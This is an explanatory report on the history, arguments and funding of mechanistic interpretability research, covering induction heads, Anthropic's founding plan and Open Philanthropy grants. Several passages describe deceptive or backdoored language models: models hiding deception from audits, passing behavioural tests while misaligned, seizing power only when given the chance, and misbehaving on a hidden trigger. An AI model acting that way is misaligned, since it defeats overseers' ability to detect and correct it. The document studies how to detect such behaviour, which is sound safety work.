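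Christiano was not worried about scalability, the objection that had troubled Filan. He thought researchers were held back because they almost never properly understood even a small part of a network. If they learned to do that, he thought there was a very good chance they could eventually automate the same steps a person takes, efficiently enough for the largest models. They would also learn more about the general structure of networks each time, which might help them write a faster algorithm. He would change his mind if researchers had explained many small circuits but the work was not getting easier and they were learning nothing general from it.

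Automation can only scale up a method that works, so this argument assumes people can fully explain a typical piece of a network. Christiano himself expected many neurons to be complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts. He hoped people could still write algorithms they understood that performed as well, even without a simple explanation of each neuron.

In November 2021, days after the call for proposals came out, Christiano mentioned a growing "consensus about the centrality of interpretability" while explaining why he would recommend curve detectors to a newcomer. This is only one researcher's impression, but if he was right, many alignment researchers already saw interpretability as central before any money from that call could have had an effect.

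### Nineteen reasons for the same research

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022), who had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, lists 19 arguments he had heard for how the research would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He called the list scattered and early-stage, and emphasised that it was his personal opinion, not Anthropic's. Several entries came from Hubinger's post. He also included the arguments that rival developers could inspect each other's systems and so trust each other more, that regulators could require audits, and that evidence from inside a model could settle disputes about which dangers were real. In one entry, he asks whether understanding a black box needs a theory of impact at all.

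Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments. The top-rated argument was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research, and the second was that it could be used to audit models for deception. The group disagreed about when to use interpretability tools. Nanda preferred to audit finished models, because a model that gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts has no obvious way of learning to disguise them. Others preferred to use the tools during training, so that a deceptive model never develops.

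A long list of reasons for the research may mean that it is useful in many ways, or that people liked it and then looked for reasons to do it. A workshop for AI researchers in the summer of 2023 provides some evidence of the latter. The organiser of one session explains in *Impact stories for model internals* that many attendees were excited about this kind of work, and that the exercise was meant to help them think through what they were aiming for and why. By 2024, Bereska and Gavves listed a strong motivation towards AI safety as one of the main things that distinguish mechanistic interpretability from neighbouring fields.

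### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie taught interpretability to aspiring safety researchers and came to regret steering many of them towards it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) answers Nanda's list item by item. His general complaint was that people could probably achieve their goals for interpretability better without it. He deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion. About a year and a half later, he reviewed them and withdrew or softened several.

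Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, rejected the whole approach, comparing it to asking for the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. He said interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how these systems work. That is a good reason to fund some interpretability research, but it applies to a lot of basic science, and a funder with a limited safety budget can't use it to decide how much to spend. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

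Nanda had suggested that researchers might detect deception just by examining random parts of a model, without a full audit. Researchers had traced the circuit that GPT-2 small, a small language model, uses to choose "Mary" over "John" when completing a sentence, but Segerie did not see how that work would lead to detecting lies. Borrowing an argument from Hubinger, he added that a model might never think about seizing power until it had the chance, even if it would then do so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no need to plan for waking up in a jungle. In that case, an auditor who searched for deceptive thoughts beforehand would find none. Segerie expected that if a company did discover deception in a model, it would most likely do so with ordinary prompts.

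Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, replied that he valued interpretability mainly for the new abilities it might give other safety methods. For example, a tool might identify the consideration on which a model's answer depends, so that testers could build situations to probe it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, held a view closer to Segerie's. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to meet very ambitious goals to be useful, though he saw a clearer case for less detailed methods. He wanted researchers to be able to pick a part of a model at random and almost always explain it very well. He estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 200,000 pages. The curve-detector experiment had recovered half of the lost performance, but he guessed that it had captured well under 10% of what training had put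 into those neurons, because the last improvements in performance are much harder to get than the first.

In his review, Segerie conceded that "out of reach" was a little too strong and said he should have written that auditing for deception is currently much simpler without interpretability. The first major audits had relied on prompts and behaviour. He was also surprised by how well Anthropic's simple probes had detected models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden signal.

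Some researchers hoped to list all the features in a model and check whether any were dangerous, an idea known as enumerative safety. Segerie objected that a single feature is not dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to guns might help a model build weapons or recognise them, and a model needs some concept of lying to understand a detective story. Superposition makes the search harder because checking neurons one by one is no longer enough, and InceptionV1's neurons form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

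Abram Demski, who read the post while considering whether to do more interpretability work, agreed with this criticism, at least for the version of the idea that Segerie attacked. But he thought much of the rest amounted to a complaint that existing research was unimpressive, which he saw as a reason to do better research. Another reader pointed out that biologists have made progress with concepts as fuzzy as "gene" and "species", so interpretability could also progress without a precise definition of "feature".

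Segerie conceded more on this point. He wrote that he had been too confident and that the success of sparse autoencoders had surprised him, because friends of his had tried the idea and failed. He now accepted that listing features could conceivably be where interpretability ends up. He still maintained the distinction between knowing about lies and telling them. This seems to be the more serious objection, because a better method of finding features would not remove it.

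Some researchers hoped that interpretability would produce evidence that would persuade others. Christiano had hoped for a clear warning, and Nanda's list included the hope that concrete examples of deceptive models would convince sceptics and help developers agree to slow down. Segerie thought this a good aim, but said that there were other ways to show that a model is deceptive, and that direct work on policy would do more for cooperation. He also feared that attractive explanations would give people a false sense of control. He still considered outreach the best argument for interpretability, which attracted students and let him show people how little anyone understands about these systems.

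Shah suggested a narrower use for interpretability tools. After a model has done something alarming, people will disagree about whether it was deceiving them, pursuing a badly specified goal or mistaken, and the tools might settle the disagreement. This avoids Segerie's objection, because the model's behaviour alerts people to the problem and they use the tools only to explain that behaviour.

Segerie did not retract this criticism. In his review he said demonstrations of deceptive behaviour had been tremendously valuable, but most of those he had in mind did not come from interpretability. He also became less hopeful about evidence in general. In 2023 he had thought monitoring models for deception could provide a clear win for coordination, but he now doubted it because a few examples would be too messy for policymakers to act on. If he is right, evidence from interpretability might not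 persuade them either.

### Would it speed up AI development?

Interpretability could also make the problem worse by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. Hubinger reports that Olah agreed it probably would, but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm because the two would come together. If designing networks through understanding works better than automated trial and error, progress speeds up, but developers also switch to methods that should make their systems easier to align. If trial and error works better, interpretability doesn't speed up progress, but it can still be used for auditing.

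Raymond Arnold, who commented under the name Raemon, described a case that this argument leaves out. Building general intelligence might require some understanding of the networks, and a moderate amount might be enough to build it but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so understanding is evidently not required. That makes Arnold's scenario less likely, but understanding could still help people build general intelligence much faster.

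In the comments on Hubinger's post, Steven Byrnes proposed that knowing what a particular trained model is doing helps with safety, while knowing why one design performs better than another mostly helps with capabilities. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second. His team had found that neurons for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place in InceptionV1, which suggested adding more neurons there. But someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah concluded that trial and error was hard to beat, and that interpretability would bring benefits well before it accelerated capabilities.

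Olah had also interviewed machine-learning researchers at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to tell them how to improve their models, which had little to do with the safety argument. He therefore expected the field to grow much faster once interpretability could show researchers how to improve models, which is also when it would start to increase capabilities.

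Segerie claimed in 2023 that interpretability research was already causing harm. He cited new network designs inspired by induction heads, circuits that help language models continue a repeated pattern. He also cited a method for running models faster that resembled an existing interpretability technique, but this example is weak because the paper describing the method did not cite the technique. He argued that once interpretability became really useful, it would be too dangerous to publish.

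He later judged that he had probably been wrong about this. Interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities, and removing an ability from a model seemed an easier use for it than adding one, though he would not be very surprised if it eventually led to a much more efficient way of training. On Olah's reasoning, this is only partly good news, because if interpretability has not accelerated AI development, developers have probably not switched to designing systems through understanding either, and the safety case has to rely more on auditing.

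## Why did Anthropic make interpretability part of its founding plan?

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in early 2021 to build large AI models and make them safe. By May the company had publicly committed to making those models interpretable. Open Philanthropy did not invite proposals on interpretability until that autumn, so its grant programme cannot have prompted the decision.

At least eleven people left OpenAI for Anthropic, most of them in December 2020 and January 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested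 $1 billion in 2019. Those differences may explain why the group left, but they don't explain its choice of research.

### What the founders decided

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, usually a company's first large round of outside investment. It promised AI systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Its three research aims were to make large models more reliable, to develop techniques and tools to make them more interpretable, and to build human feedback more closely into their development and use. It also listed seven pieces of earlier research by its staff. Two of them, the Circuits work and the study of multimodal neurons in CLIP, came from OpenAI's Clarity team.

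Years later, Amodei wrote that he and the other founders had decided to make mechanistic interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and to focus it on language models. He was recalling this in an essay where he urged other companies to invest in the same research, so he had a reason to stress how early Anthropic committed to it. But Olah had said much the same in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, when the company had 17 staff, calling interpretability a "big bet" for Anthropic and an unusual one.

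Neither man explained what else the founders had considered. The simplest explanation for including interpretability is that Olah was one of the founders. Amodei already knew his work, and Olah seems very unlikely to have joined a laboratory that did no interpretability research. If he had stayed at OpenAI, Anthropic might still have wanted interpretable models, but it would have had far less reason to think it could produce them.

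### A company built around large models

In the interview, Olah's main argument for founding Anthropic was that safety researchers needed to work on the largest models. He thought such models were more or less inevitable and differed in kind from small ones. Some of the largest language models, for example, gave wrong answers even though they demonstrably had the right ones. Nobody could have studied this in small models, which could barely produce anything coherent. He estimated that safety researchers who had to wait for other people's models would be one to three years behind.

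Olah added that if large models turned out to be inherently dangerous, people would need compelling evidence before agreeing to a dramatic slowdown, and that evidence would have to come from large models. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Anthropic might speed up the development it was worried about. Olah sympathised, and was particularly concerned about races in which companies cut corners on safety. He thought Anthropic could avoid making such races worse if it was careful about which models it trained and how it publicised them.

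These are arguments for building large models, and they would apply equally to a company with no interest in interpretability. Olah said that interpretability researchers did not need to train large models themselves, because a few organisations could train them and many people could study the results. The researchers did need access to those models, though. He said the multimodal neurons work would have been impossible without a state-of-the-art model.

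Interpretability had a closer connection to scaling laws, which several of the founders had helped discover. These laws describe how a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. Particular skills don't improve as smoothly. Small models can't do arithmetic, for example, but models above a certain size suddenly can. Olah said Anthropic suspected that an abrupt change in the underlying circuits caused these jumps, and wanted to find out. Anthropic therefore had a use for interpretability, which might explain sudden gains that scaling laws failed to predict.

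### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the Series A. Olah said Tallinn "cares a lot about AI safety" and that individual funders, rather than venture capital firms, had joined him. These individuals included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part.

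Anthropic was a for-profit company registered as a public benefit corporation, so its charter let it put a stated mission ahead of shareholder value. AI Business pointed out that Delaware, where Anthropic was registered, requires no audit or certification of the public benefit. Olah hoped that models people could understand and trust would eventually be worth more commercially, but said the company would only do research for the time being. Having investors who cared about safety probably made it easier to focus on research.

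It is unclear how much of the $124 million paid for interpretability. Investors bought shares in the whole company, and Olah said the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster. The announcement did not give any investor's reasons. Tallinn probably approved of the research, given his concern about safety, but he might have invested just as much if the same founders had planned to work only on human feedback.

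### Starting with very small language models

The team published its first major result that December. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes an attempt to reverse-engineer some of the simplest language models the team could build. The paper lists 25 authors but marks only three, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, as core research contributors. Including Olah, probably only a few people did most of this research.

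A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and Claude, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens' lists to the current token's list. Most transformers also have layers of neurons, which process each token's list separately. The team left out the neurons and studied models with at most two layers of attention heads, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers with both heads and neurons.

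Each head adds its result to a token's list without overwriting what is already there, so researchers can study the contributions separately. For the token at position i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list for the token at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W is a grid of weights. The shares add up to 1. They determine *where* the head copies from, while W determines *what* it copies. Different weights control the two, which makes a head much easier to analyse.

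A model with no heads can only use the current token to predict the next one. It might learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one layer of heads, it can combine the current token with an earlier one. The team could read such patterns directly from the weights, and found some that looked like bugs and would be puzzling from outside the model. For example, one head might make "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The attention shares connect "in" and "at" to "keep", and W connects "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Because these steps are separate, the same head also has to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

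Even so, the complete table of what one attention head can copy has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to that of a person who knows how a large database works but can't remember everything in it.

### How an induction head works

With two layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The team found that small models used this mainly to form induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B earlier, an induction head makes B more likely to come next when A appears again.

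This example uses the text "Mrs Dursley met Mrs" and, for simplicity, treats each word as one token. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next one. A head in the second layer then compares the current token, "Mrs", with this copied information. The scores here are made up.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, copied by the first head | Second head's match with "Mrs" |
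|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0 |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | 4 |
| 3 | met | Dursley | 0 |
| 4 | Mrs | met | 0 |

The model turns scores into attention shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Position 2 gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 95% of the attention. The second head copies the token at that position, so "Dursley" becomes more likely.

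A model with one layer can't do this. A head's score for "Dursley" would depend only on "Dursley" and the current token, but an induction head's score has to depend on the token before "Dursley", and only a head in an earlier layer can supply that information.

The researchers also gave a two-layer model sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though knowing English could not have helped. Together with an analysis of the weights, this is good evidence that the heads follow a general procedure rather than a list of memorised phrases.

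But the models were far simpler than GPT-3. In a standard transformer, the neuron layers that the team had left out contain two-thirds of the parameters. Many attention heads also interact with those layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their approach could explain less than a third of the parameters. They had little success finding neurons they could interpret, which they called a major weakness. Individual neurons had been the natural starting point in image models, so the team lost its most useful tool when it moved to language.

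### Do induction heads matter in large models?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions, which lets people teach it a task by putting a few examples in the prompt.

To measure it, the researchers compared predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. Their score was in effect

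loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

A score of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability at the later position.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. Early in training, the in-context learning score jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during the same narrow window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never made this jump. The change was visible as a bump in the overall training curve. Olah had wanted to study abrupt changes like this, although this one happened during training and not between one model size and the next.

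Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so the researchers also altered the architecture. The change let each head use the preceding token directly, without help from an earlier head. If in-context learning depended on induction heads, it should then improve even in one-layer models, and it did. In deeper models, the improvement came earlier in training than it had with the original architecture.

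The researchers got their strongest evidence by silencing individual heads in small models, more than 50,000 times in all, and measuring the effect. In the models without neuron layers, nearly all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

They did not do this for their largest models, partly because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. Instead they showed that some of the heads that copied random sequences in the 13-billion-parameter model could also do more abstract things. One helped translate between English, French and German by finding the matching word in an earlier sentence and attending to what came next. These examples make it plausible that the same mechanism could support more flexible learning, but they are too few to show that it accounts for most of that learning.

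Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, no neuron layers | Small models with neuron layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and the known mechanism |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

"Medium" seems generous for the last entry. The researchers acknowledged that large models might form other combinations of heads at the same moment, and that these could matter more. They also trained each model only once, and had 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one.

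Another problem is that the score starts at the 50th token, while large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten. After the jump, a tiny two-layer model scored about the same as the 13-billion-parameter model. So even a complete explanation of the score might not explain why large models are so much better at learning from a prompt.

The connection to safety was also indirect. Some researchers feared that in-context learning might involve a hidden optimisation process inside the model, with goals of its own. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this, and thought induction heads were the main mechanism behind in-context learning, at least in small models. They also hoped that studying one abrupt change closely would help people prepare for others, such as the sudden appearance of dangerous behaviour. They called their work a very preliminary step.

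### A second round, led by the head of FTX

In April 2022, the month after that paper, Anthropic, which now had about 40 staff, announced a Series B of $580 million, nearly five times its first round. It reported progress in reverse-engineering small language models mathematically, and wrote that it had "begun to understand" the source of pattern-matching behaviour in large ones. This fairly described the two papers. The company also wanted tools to look further inside models, so that it could be confident its safeguards worked.

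Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, led the round. Two of his associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The announcement again gave no investor's reasons, and Anthropic said it would spend the money on large-scale experimental infrastructure. Anthropic could show investors its results on induction heads, but also its methods for making language models more helpful and less harmful, which were closer to a product.

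In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) recalled a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Olah suspected that quite a few others agreed, and invited them to discuss their doubts.

His own main worry was superposition, in which a model represents features in overlapping directions. His team had by then demonstrated it in toy models. He ultimately wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do a particular thing in any situation, which would require showing that none of its features contribute to doing it. If superposition hides some features, researchers can't know that they have found them all, and one that is rarely active might cause completely different behaviour.

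Olah thought superposition was much worse in language models than in image models, largely because features in language models are rarer and so easier to overlap. A photograph contains many vertical edges, but his name might come up once in 100 million tokens. He was more optimistic about scaling interpretability up, which other safety researchers had raised as a problem in 2019, but thought it was hard to start on that while the features still overlapped.

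### A bet for the medium-hard case

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gave the company's fullest explanation of how interpretability fitted its strategy. It appeared two years after the founding, so the founders may have worked out some of the reasoning in between. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and so wanted a portfolio of research that would be useful across a range of cases.

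If alignment is easy, existing methods are already largely sufficient, and catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does. These methods include training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise itself according to written principles. Interpretability might help show that systems are safe, but the world could probably manage without it.

Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference in the middle of the range. In "medium-easy" cases, it thought researchers could make a lot of progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. Mechanistic interpretability seemed the most promising approach in "medium-hard" cases.

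The harder alignment was, the more Anthropic expected to rely on research that tests whether models are really aligned, including interpretability. If alignment turned out to be practically impossible, Anthropic thought its job would be to prove that safety methods don't work and persuade the world to stop developing dangerous systems.

Anthropic also wanted to use interpretability to tell these cases apart. As Olah had already argued, a deceptive model might pass every behavioural test, so good results would not show whether alignment was easy or the model was deceptive. Anthropic wrote that distinguishing the two seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

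The argument is stronger for finding deception than for ruling it out. If researchers found a mechanism that made a model behave well only during tests, they would have good reason to raise the alarm. If they found nothing, the model might be safe or their tools might be inadequate, and the tools are more likely to be inadequate in the cases where alignment is hardest.

At least part of the portfolio argument goes back to the company's first year, 2021, when Olah described a similar range of hopes. Ideally, researchers would understand a powerful system completely. Failing that, they might understand enough to tell whether it was being manipulative, or at least catch some problems and get a second chance. Even tools that were unreliable on the final system could show how common problems were becoming as models grew.

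In 2023, interpretability was central to Anthropic's plan but didn't clearly rank above everything else in it. Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet" and listed it in the essay as one of six research directions. The company thought that scaling supervision, which means using AI to help people oversee AI, might be the most promising way to train safe systems that surpass human abilities. It made a similar claim about rewarding models for following sound procedures instead of achieving results.

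Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found the essay unpersuasive on AI risk, partly because Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom he expected to gain from faster development. Those incentives don't affect the scientific case for interpretability, but they matter for the claim that evidence from inside a model would lead the company to stop. Anthropic promised to change direction if other research looked more promising, but did not say what result would make it abandon the bet, or by when.

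## How did philanthropic and public money reach interpretability?

In October 2021, five months after Anthropic announced its plans, Open Philanthropy invited researchers everywhere to apply for grants in four areas of AI alignment, including interpretability. About a quarter of the recipients worked on interpretability. Open Philanthropy funded more of this research in the following years, but the grants it earmarked for interpretability were small compared with its other spending on AI safety. Larger programmes followed in 2025 and 2026, and by then funders wanted a different kind of interpretability research.

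### What the 2021 call asked for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million for projects lasting up to two years. An earlier draft had set the limit at $750,000. Researchers could apply from a university, from a company or on their own, under one of four research directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks from AI
- better techniques for training AI with human feedback
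- interpretability
- truthful and honest AI

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the call, worried that very capable AI systems would learn harmful objectives and seek power to achieve them. They focused on systems that people train by rating their behaviour. Such training can fail even if every rating is right. Suppose a company trains a purchasing program in towns where the cheapest supplier is also the most reliable. The program might learn to look for the cheapest supplier, and nobody would notice until the company used it in a town where the cheapest supplier delivers late. Open Philanthropy hoped interpretability would uncover failures nobody had anticipated and help ensure that future models don't pursue the wrong objective in situations their training didn't cover.

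Applicants had to explain how their project would help prevent such failures, or otherwise make AI systems less likely to take control from people. Open Philanthropy told them to spend most of their two to five pages on the research itself, but warned that it would examine the safety explanation critically. Even a researcher who was mainly curious about neural networks had a good reason to describe the work as a safety project, so a safety argument in a successful proposal is weak evidence of why the researcher wanted to do the work.

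Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the description of the interpretability topic for Bergal and Beckstead. Besides his argument about unknown problems, it set six requirements:

1. The research should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
2. A rigorous account of a small part of a model is better than a looser account of the whole.
3. Methods should be able to find algorithms that nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
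4. They should work on standard, widely used networks.
5. They should offer a plausible path to understanding a network completely.
6. They should plausibly scale to that complete understanding, given enough human effort.

On the last point, Olah was willing to accept methods that needed a lot of labour, but not ones where the labour grows exponentially. Examining neurons one at a time takes twice as long for 40 neurons as for 20, but examining every combination of neurons means checking about a million combinations for 20 neurons and about a trillion for 40.

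These requirements ruled out much of what other researchers called interpretability. Saliency maps don't describe an algorithm, so they fail the first requirement. Basic probing fails the third, because a probe can only find properties that someone thought to label, such as whether a sentence is true. Olah wrote that he was open to other ideas but expected most proposals to resemble the Circuits work.

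Open Philanthropy had let Olah, a leading advocate of one approach, define the topic, and his requirements closely describe his own research. Few people were better qualified to write them, but they reflect his view of good interpretability research and are not evidence that Open Philanthropy had compared his approach with others and found it better.

Olah also gave a practical reason to fund this work. He described studying new features and circuits as comparatively low-risk, because a newcomer could reliably find something new and get a fairly interesting result. That suits a funder making two-year grants to people it doesn't know well. However, a grantee could get such a result without making any progress on models large enough to be dangerous. Olah named scale as the main weakness of the circuits approach, and the funder said in its call that it was particularly interested in proposals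 to address it.

He also wrote that if researchers fully understood one modern network, society might become much more willing to invest in reverse engineering.

### Who received the money

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended grants totalling $14,459,002. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, grouped by research direction. The first group is David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. A later version from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the first four under "Interpretability". MacDiarmid and Wang almost certainly belonged there too.

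| Research direction | Recipients in the 2022 list | Recipients in the May 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | 2 |
| Human feedback | 7 | 7 |
| Truthful and honest AI | 7 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

The two interpretability groups are the same size but have different members. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy revised the list, adding Surya Ganguli of Stanford and raising the total to $15,700,072. It dropped MacDiarmid, Wang and the other two recipients with no institution beside their names, so it may have started recording grants to individuals elsewhere. By May 2025, Good Ventures' version of the list also included Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel and gave a total of $16,604,737.

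Neither organisation breaks down the total by research direction. If every project kept to the $1 million limit, the six interpretability recipients in the 2022 list received at most $6 million in total. An equal split among all 24 would have given those six about $3.6 million, but there is no reason to think the grants were equal.

Human feedback and truthful AI each had more recipients under the call than interpretability did. These two subjects are closely related, since both concern what people can teach a model through its answers. The list doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy preferred them, because the number of recipients also depended on how many good proposals it received for each subject.

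The awards brought in researchers from outside the AI companies. Open Philanthropy's money went mostly to universities, where professors could use it to support students and research staff.

### Follow-up grants and general support

Open Philanthropy had said that it would not renew these grants but might invite grantees who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, seems to be an example. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. It added $116,072 in September 2023 so that Sam Marks could work on mechanistic interpretability in Bau's lab as a postdoctoral researcher. In 2024, it made another two-year grant, of $1,095,017. The three grants total about $1.8 million, on top of whatever Bau received in April 2022.

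Several other grants were explicitly for interpretability. Good Ventures lists a $743,500 grant for research at Stanford under Christopher Potts. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, which also planned to write free course materials and run a mentorship programme. Neel Nanda, who compiled the list of theories of impact, got $70,000 from Open Philanthropy for independent research.

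Open Philanthropy also recommended $50,000 for interpretability research at FAR AI, a non-profit, and another $100,000 for FAR AI to try to design a more interpretable alternative to the transformer. The start-up Leap Labs received $230,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, which copies Open Philanthropy's record. Counting Bau's three, these nine grants total about $3.7 million.

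Two of the descriptions explain how funders chose recipients. Open Philanthropy made the Leap Labs grant primarily because an outside technical adviser recommended it. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended a grant to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* says that Longview looked at their track record, consulted other researchers and met the pair to discuss their plans. Reputation and personal recommendations evidently mattered, as they do in most grantmaking, but they help explain why a funder chose a particular interpretability group more than why it chose interpretability.

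The largest sums went to Redwood Research, whose researchers traced the GPT-2 small circuit that Segerie later discussed. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood totalling $9,420,000 in 2021, and Beckstead, who also ran the call for proposals, investigated them. Open Philanthropy recommended another $10,700,000 in August 2022 and $5,300,000 in 2023, bringing the total to $25.4 million, almost seven times the combined value of the nine earmarked grants.

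All of Open Philanthropy's funding for Redwood was general support, which an organisation can spend as it likes, and Redwood also did other kinds of safety research. If Redwood spent just 15% of the money on interpretability, that would exceed the nine earmarked grants combined. But Open Philanthropy might have given Redwood as much even if Redwood had done no interpretability research, so these grants are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy favoured the subject.

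The research organisation Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data and network design determine the way a model generalises. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists two grants from January 2025 totalling $1,557,000. This money counts as interpretability funding if the term includes the study of how a network's structure develops, but might not if it means explaining a particular trained model.

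Other funders paid for interpretability in these years. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made grants across AI safety, and OpenAI included interpretability in its Superalignment Fast Grants. The US National Science Foundation funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives academics access to the internals of large models. Grants to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, supported people working on many subjects, including interpretability.

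### How much of Open Philanthropy's safety budget?

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts the grants in Open Philanthropy's database by research area and counts $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024. Of that, 68% paid for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do or how they behave. Interpretability shared the remaining 32%, about $9 million, with robustness, value alignment, forecasting, training and other work. Bau's 2024 grant would be about 4% of the $28 million.

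The author usually classified grants by name alone and warned that there were definitely errors. General support for an organisation like Redwood is particularly hard to classify this way. But no plausible correction would make interpretability the largest item in 2024. A single programme can also change one year's figures considerably, as most of the money for evaluations came from a separate call for proposals on testing language models.

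Outside evaluations, the author found a steep decline:

| Year | Technical safety grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

*UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the news publication Transformer, gives a similar estimate of about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

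Open Philanthropy was therefore giving much less to technical safety research outside evaluations just as interest in interpretability was growing quickly. This doesn't necessarily mean it had lost interest. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote that the organisation had too few staff to assess grants, partly because it struggled to hire people with the right technical background, and that this had held it back. He added that when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

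If Favaloro is right, the amount of money interpretability received in a given year depended partly on how many grantmakers Open Philanthropy employed. A smaller total would therefore be weak evidence that Open Philanthropy thought the research was less promising.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted in 2025

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy announced a much larger call, a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, across 21 research areas in five clusters. It starred its favourite areas and marked three in which it would hold proposals to a high standard.

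| Cluster | Areas | Starred |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 |

Model transparency, the cluster that covers most interpretability, had more areas than any other but only one star. Adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a model behave safely and another tries to make it fail, had four stars across its five areas. Counting areas alone would make interpretability look more favoured than it was.

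The clusters also don't match interpretability exactly. Model transparency includes work on smaller models that do more of their reasoning in writing, which someone could study without looking at activations. In the starred area under "Trust from first principles", researchers use a model's internals to try to estimate how likely it is to misbehave in ways too rare to find by sampling its outputs.

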